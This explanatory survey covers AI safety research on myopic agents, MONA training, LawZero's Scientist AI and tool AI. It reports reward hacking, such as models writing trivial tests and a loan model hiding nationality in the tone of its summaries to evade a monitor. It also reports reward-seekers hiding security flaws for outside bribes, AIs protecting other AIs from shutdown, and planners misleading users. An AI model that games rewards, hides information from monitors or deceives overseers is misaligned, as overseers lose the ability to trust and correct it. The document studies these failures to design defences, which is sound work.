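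Refraining can be better even if the agent's choice does not always match its predecessor's. If c is the probability that the two choices match, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10c and refraining has one of −10(1 − c), so refraining is better whenever c is above 0.55. An agent that counts only what its action causes will still press, because it cannot affect a choice its predecessor has already made.

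Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button instead causes a loss of 10 for every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 will press it, but one that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past step 1,000 will not, because its expected loss is greater than the gain of 1. A model that cannot tell whether it is in training or deployment could similarly behave with deployment in mind.

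The post draws a comparison with two selfish players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Ordinarily neither has a reason to cooperate. But if their moves have a 50% chance of being swapped, each expects 0.5 whenever exactly one of them defects. Each player, though still just as selfish, then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, getting 1 instead of 0.5 against a cooperator and 0.5 instead of −1 against a defector.

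In a stranger case, an agent can press one of two buttons. STOP ends the run and gives the agent +1, while DEFERENCE gives the agent −1 and its predecessor +10. STOP looks better for the agent unless it suspects that it exists only in a simulation, which its predecessor is using to decide whether to let it exist. It may then press DEFERENCE to improve its chances of being allowed to exist.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents with a "dumb decision theory" that ignores all such considerations. These agents would defect against copies of themselves, never doubt where they are in time, and never turn themselves into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by what they cause, meets most of these requirements but not the last, because an agent that follows it can see that it would often do better with another theory and may rewrite itself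 to follow that one. A commenter added that being sure of its situation is not enough, since an agent could be sure that it was in a simulation.

Even an agent that met every requirement could behave in any way, because some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions, just as a contrived utility function fits DevilBot. For example, the agent might have the myopic goal of not pressing the button and pursue it again in every episode. Knowing that a system is myopic therefore does not rule out any behavior unless one also knows something about its goal.

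The post gives the example of an agent whose goal at every step is to do well in training. Such an agent would be myopic and perform well, but it would not be safe. The post calls this unlikely in practice, because the goal is more complicated than most training objectives and training probably could not reach it through a series of small improvements. This argument depends on how training works, not on myopia.

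### Hidden incentives

The button problem involves agents that reason about their own situation. Krueger and colleagues had already found that simple learning algorithms could develop the same behaviour without reasoning at all.

They studied systems whose outputs change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by learning what its readers like, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away may exist but remain hidden from the algorithm, meaning it would not learn to pursue that incentive however long it trained. The team built two small tests to find out when such incentives stop being hidden.

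In the prediction test, a learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier.

In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

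| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers gave future rewards no weight in training, so an agent that mostly cooperated failed the test.

Learners passed both tests under ordinary training. The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best, and randomly adjusts the learners' settings. With large populations, learners often failed the tests. Each learner's own updates were still myopic, but selection favoured learners whose earlier sacrifices were now raising their scores.

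Some failures occurred even when selection happened after each step, so a longer horizon does not explain them all. The researchers suspected that the algorithm also picked up a correlation between an agent's present and past moves. They tested this with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the average reward from each action. With no outer selection and no weight on future rewards, Q-learning agents still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

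This can happen because an agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its records of cooperating come right after it cooperated, and most of its records of defecting come right after it defected. If a fraction c of each kind of record repeats the previous move, the average reward is 0.5 − c for defecting and c − 1 for cooperating, so cooperating has the higher average once c is above 0.75. This matches the conclusion of the superrational argument, though the algorithm does not represent a predecessor.

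The team also simulated a news site where recommendations changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the site. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, the extra shift in interests appeared only above 60% accuracy. Testing a weak system may therefore miss effects that a stronger one would have.

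Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner made a sacrifice, another would get the benefit. This brought undesired behaviour close to its ordinary level in both small tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with ten learners. The method did not work well on the simulated news site.

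A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* later applied these results to reward-seeking AI agents. The most common reinforcement learning methods adjust the probability of individual actions, which should teach such agents to defect against one another if their training includes suitable games. Selection among whole models could favour collusion instead. A company selects among whole models when it trains several versions of a language model and keeps the one with the best results, even if each version's training is strictly myopic.

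Testing a language model directly is harder, because its choice may have a myopic explanation. Suppose a prompt asks the model to choose A or B at random, where A stands for an offensive sentence. A model that avoids A may be anticipating that it will have to write out the sentence, or it may have learned only that labels beside offensive text tend to score badly, which requires no concern for later tokens. Researchers would have to show that the model avoids A more often when it expects to repeat the sentence in full.

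### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Developers can also deliberately make a system myopic when they want it to have long-term effects. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, in which the agent learns to choose each action only for its immediate reward. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later.

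Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. At step i, it favours the action a that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[Σ_{j > i} γ^(j−i) r_j],

where s_i is the current state, r is the reward, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces the sum over the future with an approval term:

r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of the action's future value, made without seeing what the action leads to. The team used a formal analysis of incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive at step i to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

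MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in an undesired way through steps that only work together. The researchers tested it in three environments and gave ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards in each comparison.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured score rose, but it scored low on better, hidden tests. Across ten training runs per method, MONA produced a lower measured score and better code. The team had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

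The second environment involved loans. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. After ordinary training, the model's decisions were too accurate for a model without access to nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1.

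The model had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio when the applicant was Welsh, but when the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it included a warning that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing nationality sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary model's decisions but not the MONA model's, which scored about as well as possible without the information.

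The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent can earn a second reward by blocking the camera first. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures for neural-network agents, taken from the original team's published data. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

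### What MONA costs

The method's safety depends heavily on where approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and the result determined the approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the fixed model through the tone of its summaries, and reward hacking returned. The agent was still optimising a single step, but that step's reward now contained information about the outcome, as the bank forecaster's does.

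Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, which limits what the agent can learn. The researchers give the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn it.

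MONA can reduce an agent's performance, but it does not cap it at human level. If approval equals the true future value of an action under the best possible strategy, MONA finds that strategy. If approval equals the value of continuing as a human expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert, and it can do better by choosing the best action at each step. If approval is less accurate, developers may need to let the agent optimise over several steps for it to perform well, but longer horizons made reward hacking more likely in Camera Dropbox. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could usually detect and correct. They intended it for much more capable successors.

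Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple learned classifiers that estimated the probabilities of intended behaviour and of hacking. Approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The result does show that an imperfect overseer can greatly reduce capability, at least early in training.

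MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A persuasive agent could mislead the overseer about the action under review, since it still has an incentive to win approval for that action. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate, and nobody knows how small that is for a highly capable system.

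A successful MONA agent is thus not goal-agnostic, because it seeks approval, which is a fact about the world outside it. The method removes the agent's incentive to plan long-term and leaves that planning to the overseer.

### Reward-seekers and distant incentives

As janus warned, a model trained on a myopic objective might not be myopic. It might, for example, come to care about reward itself. In July 2026, OpenAI defined reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. A reward-seeking model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or use it to protect another goal from being trained away.

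Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) places reward-seekers in a wider family of AIs, some of which would try to maximise the return on a single action instead of the reward for a whole episode. These AIs would typically behave like reward-seekers and be just as useful, but they might be less likely to seize power. This is the hope behind value myopia, applied to a model that already has goals about the world.

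A short horizon may not protect such a model from outside influence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research raised the issue in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that many of these systems would be easy to satisfy, so other people or AIs could recruit them in a bid for power. The systems might even respond to incentives from someone who never had access to the project that built them.

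The button problem suggests how this could work. Suppose a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for reporting a security flaw. An outsider credibly promises to run many simulations of the same situation, in which hiding the flaw earns 10. The model maximizes only the reward in its current episode, but nothing in its input shows whether that episode is real or simulated. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, hiding the flaw has an expected reward of 10p and reporting it has an expected reward of 1 − p. Hiding the flaw therefore has the higher expected reward once p exceeds 1/11, about 9%.

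It is uncertain whether real models would reason this way, because the outsider has to be believable and simulated reward has to count toward the model's goal. The commenter who expected current methods to discourage collusion was less confident here, because training may put little or no pressure on models to ignore such offers. In ordinary training, no outsider makes these offers, so a model that would accept one earns the same reward as a model that would refuse.

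The deployed system adds another route to long-term behaviour. Redwood Research describes how one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, and pass the goal to other copies through shared context or persistent memory. This could happen even if every copy started out caring only about its own episode. An outsider couldn't bribe an ideal goal-agnostic predictor, because its utility function doesn't include any payment made after its output, but the predictor could still produce a character who accepts the bribe.

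## Is a goal-agnostic system an agent?

An ideal goal-agnostic predictor is an agent by one common definition but not by another. Decision theorists often count anything as an agent if it acts as if it maximises expected utility. The ideal predictor qualifies because it always gives the output that its utility function ranks highest. Safety researchers more often mean a system that takes steps in the world to bring about outcomes it prefers. The ideal predictor takes no such steps, although a character it produces may.

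LawZero, founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has produced the most complete design for a system that is non-agentic by the safety researchers' test. The design, called Scientist AI, has much in common with a goal-agnostic predictor, but a non-agentic system may or may not be goal-agnostic, depending on how developers remove the agency.

### The utility test

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, counts a system as an agent if it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over whole courses of events. A course of events includes the system's own actions, so porby's idealised predictor, whose utility function covers only its outputs, is an agent by this test.

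The test is very permissive, since any behaviour maximises some utility function. But it does show that the predictor's utility function needs careful wording. For a given input, let p be the calibrated distribution and y the distribution that the predictor outputs. The expected log loss has two parts:

H(p) + KL(p ‖ y)

The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The term KL(p ‖ y) is the extra loss from predicting y instead of p, and it is zero only when y = p. With natural logarithms, even a predictor with y = p loses 0.693 per toss on average for a fair coin and 0.325 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

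As Levine notes, a language model in training cannot affect the entropy of human writing, so it can reduce its total loss only by reducing the KL term. The two aims differ once outputs can influence later inputs. An agent that wanted a low total loss would have a reason to replace the fair coin with the biased one. In the extreme case, a creature that wanted only to avoid surprise would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. The ideal goal-agnostic predictor has to be an agent that wants only a low KL term, and it would leave the coins alone because it can reach zero with either.

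### The test of action in the world

A thermostat keeps a room warm by turning on the heater when the temperature drops. Levine imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead. When the room cools, the thermostat then turns on the air conditioner and makes the room even colder. An agent that kept reaching its goal after such changes would have to track the effects of its actions.

This suggests testing for instrumental action by changing what an output leads to and checking whether the system changes the output to get the same result. Suppose a city closes its outdoor market whenever a system forecasts rain. If the city instead closed the market whenever the system forecast dry weather, a system that wanted the market open would reverse its forecasts. An ideal predictor would keep its forecasts the same, because the rule doesn't affect the chance of rain.

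However, behaviour alone cannot show what a system's goal is. If a delivery drone sets a pizza down on a highway, its goal may be to put the pizza there, or its map may mark the highway as the customer's address. Levine cites a result that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Anyone who infers a system's goals from its behaviour must therefore assume something about its beliefs, just as porby must assume a standard of simplicity.

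Levine also explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt. If an agent does well across a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, its choices and its utility function are enough to work out an accurate causal model of the parts of the world that matter to it. But a system can have an accurate causal model without having any goal, and LawZero wants to build such a system.

### Limiting two parts of agency

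The project began with *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a non-agentic system as a foundation for safe superintelligence. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio suggested using such systems to monitor agents and described them as a possible first step towards safe agents.

Fornasiere and colleagues' March 2026 overview explains the design using their three parts of agency. A highly intelligent, goal-directed system cannot affect the world without affordances, and a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them toward any particular outcome. The Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with narrow affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

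On one definition, a system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome in its environment over another, all else being equal. An ordinary classifier trained with log loss is not goal-directed in this sense, but it would be if its developers doubled the weight on one class. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. The ordinary classifier learns to output 0.3. With double weight on illness, the expected loss from outputting q is −0.6 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46.

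This standard is stricter than porby's in one respect. The biased classifier's utility function still concerns only its outputs, so the classifier could satisfy porby's preference clause but fail LawZero's test.

### Treating statements as evidence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes the formal version of the design. The predictor takes two statements, x and y, and outputs Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad prior, such as one that favours simple explanations, and updating on all the data.

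Most of the data would come from the same text that language models learn from, but in a different form. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the record is that the website made this claim on a certain date, which is true even though the Earth isn't flat. A separate, factual form is reserved for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems.

Hypotheses are also stated in the factual form. Whenever a record reports a claim, a component called the explainer must include the claim's truth among the hidden facts that might explain the record, and the predictor must assign it a probability. A thousand posts claiming that the Earth is flat would then teach the predictor about the people who write them. Users can later use the factual form to ask what shape the Earth is, instead of asking what somebody would say about it.

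LawZero adopted this scheme because its researchers think that imitating human text also teaches a model human drives. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio pointed to experiments where AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. A system gains no obvious reward from this, but people often protect others like themselves.

The scheme depends on the factual form working in areas where the data contain almost no verified facts. A predictor would learn it largely from mathematics, code and measurements, then have to apply it to questions about psychology or politics. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because facts explain more than reports do. For example, one real property of a chemical can account for what dozens of laboratories wrote about it. They treat this as a premise to be tested. When the interviewer suggested that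 the method might fail outside the sciences, Bengio replied that the predictor would then give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would be a fairly safe way to fail, but this also needs testing, because the predictor might instead be confidently wrong.

### One villain, two predictors

The difference from a language model is easiest to see with a single prompt. Suppose a criminal has locked a hospital's files and demanded a ransom. The prompt contains the messages between them, ending with the hospital's offer to pay half.

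A text predictor given a ransom negotiation between a criminal and a hospital continues it by writing the criminal's next message. The message might threaten to publish patient records, in words chosen to frighten the hospital's managers. The model isn't trying to get the ransom, but the simulacrum, the character it simulates, is. If the software around the model can send emails, the threat may reach a real person.

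LawZero's predictor takes a statement, such as "the criminal will publish patient records within a day", and might assign it a probability of 0.35. To estimate this well, it may have to reason about the criminal's aims as carefully as the text predictor does, but its output is an estimate of what the criminal will do, not an action on the criminal's behalf. The hospital could use the estimate to decide whether to warn its patients.

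Both models could be goal-agnostic. The rarity clause should be easier for the truth predictor to meet, because it outputs a single probability, which could not contain a working plan for causing harm the way a long random sample of text could.

However, the gap between the two is smaller than it looks. Bengio and colleagues show how to recover an ordinary language model from theirs by asking, for each possible next word, how likely the text is to continue with it. Software that repeatedly picked words using these probabilities would write the criminal's message. The predictor can therefore be used to imitate the criminal, and whether it remains a non-agent depends partly on what people build around it.

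Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Taken literally, this rule would also stop the hospital from asking about the criminal.

### Training without regard to consequences

The other main part of the design is consequence-invariant training. Informally, nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause once people use them. This rule covers the loss, the method of updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. That choice matters because, in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selection among learners brought out incentives that ordinary training had left hidden. The rule is hard to follow in practice because developers normally want to keep whichever version works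 best for their users.

Under the rule, the predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues have it answer questions of the form "if the system announced q, what would happen?" In the bank-run example, each such question has one right answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose.

Both 0.1 and 0.95 would be accurate if announced, so something still has to choose between them. The design gives this decision to the scaffold, the software around the predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the answer with less predicted harm, which here is 0.1. For the bank whose risk rises with the announced figure, only 0.4 would still be accurate once announced, so the system would announce 0.4 rather than 0.18, which would be falsely reassuring.

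The March overview suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the answer that commits least about the future. If a calm bank had only a 1% chance of failing, the choice would be between 0.01 and 0.95. The rule would select 0.95 because it is less certain, and that answer would start a bank run. Choosing the safer answer avoids the run, but it gives the deployed system a preference about the world, even if the predictor has none.

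The formal definition of consequence invariance uses symmetry. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities in the prior. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves one step left or right along a number line at each turn. If a predictor announces a probability of moving right between 0.25 and 0.75, that becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore steer the point without ever being wrong. But if swapping left and right is one of the allowed symmetries, any push to the right at position 3 must be matched by an equal push to the left at −3. Steering towards 5 from everywhere would require pushing right at both positions, so the definition rules it out.

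The definition allows a system to steer towards 0 by pushing left at 3 and right at −3. It protects only against goals that the symmetries would move, and the researchers have not worked out how many real goals that includes.

They prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, since σ changes neither the prior nor the past data. A half-trained network makes lopsided errors, so it will almost certainly fail the definition. They therefore require the training process to be invariant instead. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from the outside, and that the exact relationship between the informal rule and the formal definition is unsettled.

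### Why deception should be costly and rare

Fornasiere and colleagues see a danger that a network will acquire a goal partway through training. A network with random parameters is too incoherent to pursue a goal, and the posterior at the end of training doesn't have one.

The safety argument assumes that a guardrail checks every answer. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the predictor estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of harm above a set limit despite these checks.

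For harms that take many steps, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate the risk repeatedly and in a coordinated way. Training penalises each underestimate because it departs from the posterior. Such predictors should also be rare. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and lets it gradually harm 100 users by sending each of them 100 dangerous messages. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make them all.

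The main theorem puts a limit on the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialised predictors, R is the largest share that are dangerous at any one level of training loss. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors at any level. If R were 10^−12 and C were 1,000, for example, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most 10^−9.

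The proof is short. At each level of loss, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R, so the overall share is also at most C × R. The hard part is showing that R and C are small, and nobody can compute either one. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

The case for a small R is less secure than the chatbot figure suggests. A neural network's errors are not independent, and a single flaw, such as overlooking harm that builds up slowly, could produce all 10,000 at once. The researchers say that the theorem does not assume independence. They also warn that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the training loss barely penalises harmful errors.

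In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio asked what evil could come from a randomly initialised network. A typical random network is harmless because it can't do anything. But R also covers the extraordinarily rare random networks that predict as well as a trained one, and showing that these are harmless requires a separate argument. Researchers could disprove a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

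A simpler result in the same paper does not depend on C or R. If the predictor gets close enough to the posterior, the system is as safe as it would be with the posterior. This result offers no protection earlier in training, and it assumes that the posterior's guardrail is good enough. That assumption could fail because many releases that each look acceptable could still add up to serious harm, or because the data might contain too little information for even an ideal reasoner to recognise a danger.

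Bengio and colleagues do not report a trained system. They specify what converting raw text into records must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of it.

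The theorem resembles porby's rarity clause, but it samples the systems that a training process might produce, not the behaviour of a single system.

### Does non-agency guarantee goal agnosticism?

Developers could make a system non-agentic by taking away its means of action. Suppose they disconnect DevilBot, which prefers the worst possible outcomes, from everything except a screen nobody looks at. DevilBot can no longer affect the world, so it scores very low on LawZero's scale of agency. But it still prefers those outcomes whatever its input, so it fails the preference clause. If somebody later connects it to the internet, it will act on that preference.

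A narrow output can still affect the world. A single number can start a bank run, and 10,000 answers to yes-or-no questions can let a harmful chatbot through. A system with goals could use even these outputs, so LawZero also tries to prevent goals from forming.

The thermostat with its dial fixed at 72 degrees shows that removing intelligence doesn't produce goal agnosticism either. Removing goal-directedness comes much closer, because a system that favours no outcome in its environment meets the preference clause. But it may still fail the rarity clause. For example, Fornasiere and colleagues would not call a text predictor trained only on the messages of violent extortionists goal-directed relative to its training text. Yet almost every sample would simulate an extortionist, and a capable enough model would simulate dangerous ones by default.

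Conversely, a goal-agnostic model is not an agent by the test of action in the world, at least by default. The simulacra and the deployed system can still be agents, as the criminal in the hospital example shows.

### The critics' case

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, says the critics doubt that the approach would be technically solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late, because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match.

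*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that a truthful answer to how to cure cancer could include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, but safety then depends on it recognising the danger in a plan that its users may badly want to follow.

The post also objects that nobody can work out causes from passive data without acting or making causal assumptions. A correlation between A and B may mean that A causes B, B causes A, something else causes both, or the sample is skewed. A commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, because causes usually come before effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that a system relying on these assumptions would only be indexing human knowledge.

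The data are better than that answer implies, because scientific records include a vast number of experiments in which people did intervene, and a predictor can learn from those without intervening itself. Bengio and colleagues also build in causal assumptions, such as that the same mechanisms operate in the past and the future. The objection is stronger for questions that no existing experiment settles. If two theories fit all the data equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them rather than looking for a test. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor could estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal. People or an agent would still have to run the experiment, so a lab that lets its AI experiment freely might learn faster.

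Bengio said the new method could use the same network designs and raw text as current models, so a training run should cost about the same. But adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double a company's computing bill, though a specialised guardrail might need less computing. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, but a full-scale model would cost billions.

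Bengio responds to the worry about time by proposing to start with an imperfect version. LawZero plans to fine-tune an existing model into a guardrail and, for comparison, to train small models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch. The mathematical guarantees require training from scratch, so they would not cover the fine-tuned version, which is the one most likely to be useful soon. The benefits of the fine-tuned version are also hard to measure, because LawZero has found that most open-weight models do worse on standard benchmarks after any fine-tuning, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests.

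Bengio also expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because it has to reason in explicit steps and look for causes. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the method if that were true. Bengio replied that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to what they already do. Both explanations are plausible, but only trained models can provide evidence of greater capability.

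### Building an agent on a non-agent

Customers want agents, and Bengio now says that LawZero can provide a safe one. In the basic construction, software queries the predictor for the probability that each possible action will achieve the user's goal without causing harm, then takes the action with the highest probability.

Searching for the best action also finds the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000 and a search considers 10,000 harmful actions, about ten will pass, and the search may select one because it achieves the user's goal so well. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this approach would be hopeless if somebody trained the agent separately to defeat the guardrail. In LawZero's plan, the same network chooses actions and judges harm, and training keeps it from optimising hard where its judgements of harm are uncertain.

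Uncertainty estimates would not catch a confident mistake. Bengio said that the guarantees do not formally depend on these estimates, because the mathematics used for the predictor can be adapted to the agent. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover such agents, and LawZero describes them as a current research direction. In April, Bengio expected the fully agentic version to take years rather than months.

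If the complete system works, it will be an agent by either test, since it will choose actions for their effects. The predictor inside it could still have no goals of its own. The user would supply the goal as part of each question, much as a user does when prompting a goal-agnostic language model.

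## Is a tool AI goal-agnostic?

A tool AI may or may not be goal-agnostic. Calling a system a tool describes its role and interface, in which a person decides what to do with its output. Goal agnosticism concerns what the system prefers, if anything. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known argument for tool AI began with a program that has both properties.

### Google Maps as the model

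Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made that case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The charity he was reviewing expected advanced AI to be an agent maximising a utility function, and he objected that almost no existing software works that way. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings.

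In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then displays A with its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries A out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can choose either mode. For example, IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidate answers with their scores.

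Karnofsky also claimed that a tool, in his sense, wants nothing and so has no reason to trick anyone, although it may misread a question and rank a bad answer first. He contrasted it with an oracle, a term he thought other writers used for either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to want to answer helpfully.

Google Maps is goal-agnostic. It favours short routes only between the points a user has entered, and no random setting would make it a dangerous optimiser. But this is because of how its engineers built it, not because it displays routes instead of driving the car.

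### The same box, with and without a goal

A route service could be a tool with a goal. In *Superintelligence 16*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a commenter imagined a future service that learns from feedback to reduce congestion by giving different drivers different advice. Suppose a driver's fastest route takes 25 minutes but runs through a crowded junction, where one more car would delay 20 other drivers by a minute each. Another route takes 30 minutes and delays nobody. A service that has learned to minimise total travel time recommends the slower route because it adds 30 minutes to the total instead of 45. The driver would choose the faster route if it were shown, so the service keeps the total lower by hiding it.

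This service only displays routes, and the driver still decides. But it favours less traffic in the city regardless of who asks or where they are going, which is an unconditional preference about the world. It also has a reason to mislead people, which Karnofsky thought a tool would lack. By his definition, such a service is no longer a tool. But then nobody can tell from a question box alone whether the system behind it is a tool, because DevilBot could use the same box and choose each answer for the harm it would do.

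A goal-agnostic system can also stop being a tool without changing internally. Suppose software uses a goal-agnostic predictor to book a trip. It queries the predictor for the command a competent travel agent would enter next, runs that command, adds the result to the text and repeats. After 40 rounds it has compared flights, chosen a hotel and spent the customer's money without anyone reviewing a step. The deployed system is now an agent, although the predictor still has no preference about whether anyone travels. A contributor to the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”, if we taboo the words?* observed that a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by replacing every "display the plan" with "execute the plan", provided that the planning is separate from the displaying and executing.

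### Why displaying a plan is not enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He argued that a planner smarter than people would have hidden dangers of its own, and that making one safe would take much the same skills as making a safe agent. He did not claim that tool AI was impossible or the wrong choice. He thought the phrase "shows you plans" hid four unsolved problems: how the program works out what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without checking every possible one, and how it explains the plan.

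Plans can be hard to explain because the reasoning behind them may be too long to convey. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check how the protein will fold. Developers could require plans that users understand, but then the planner would also be optimising the users' reactions. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

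Much therefore depends on what the planner searches for. Suppose a factory manager asks how to cut costs, and the planner can describe its ideas in different ways:

| What the screen shows | Saving | Chance that the manager agrees | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump waste in the river, described honestly | $10m | 10% | $1m |
| Repair old machines, described honestly | $6m | 90% | $5.4m |
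| Dump waste in the river, described as "a new disposal route" | $10m | 80% | $8m |

A planner that searches for the most effective message will show the misleading description. If it instead searches for the plan that would save the most if carried out, and then describes that plan by fixed rules, it will accurately describe a plan to dump waste, and the manager will probably refuse. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, suggested searching for plans instead of messages for this reason. She warned that people might still overlook a plan's flaws, but at least the search would not have selected the plan to deceive them.

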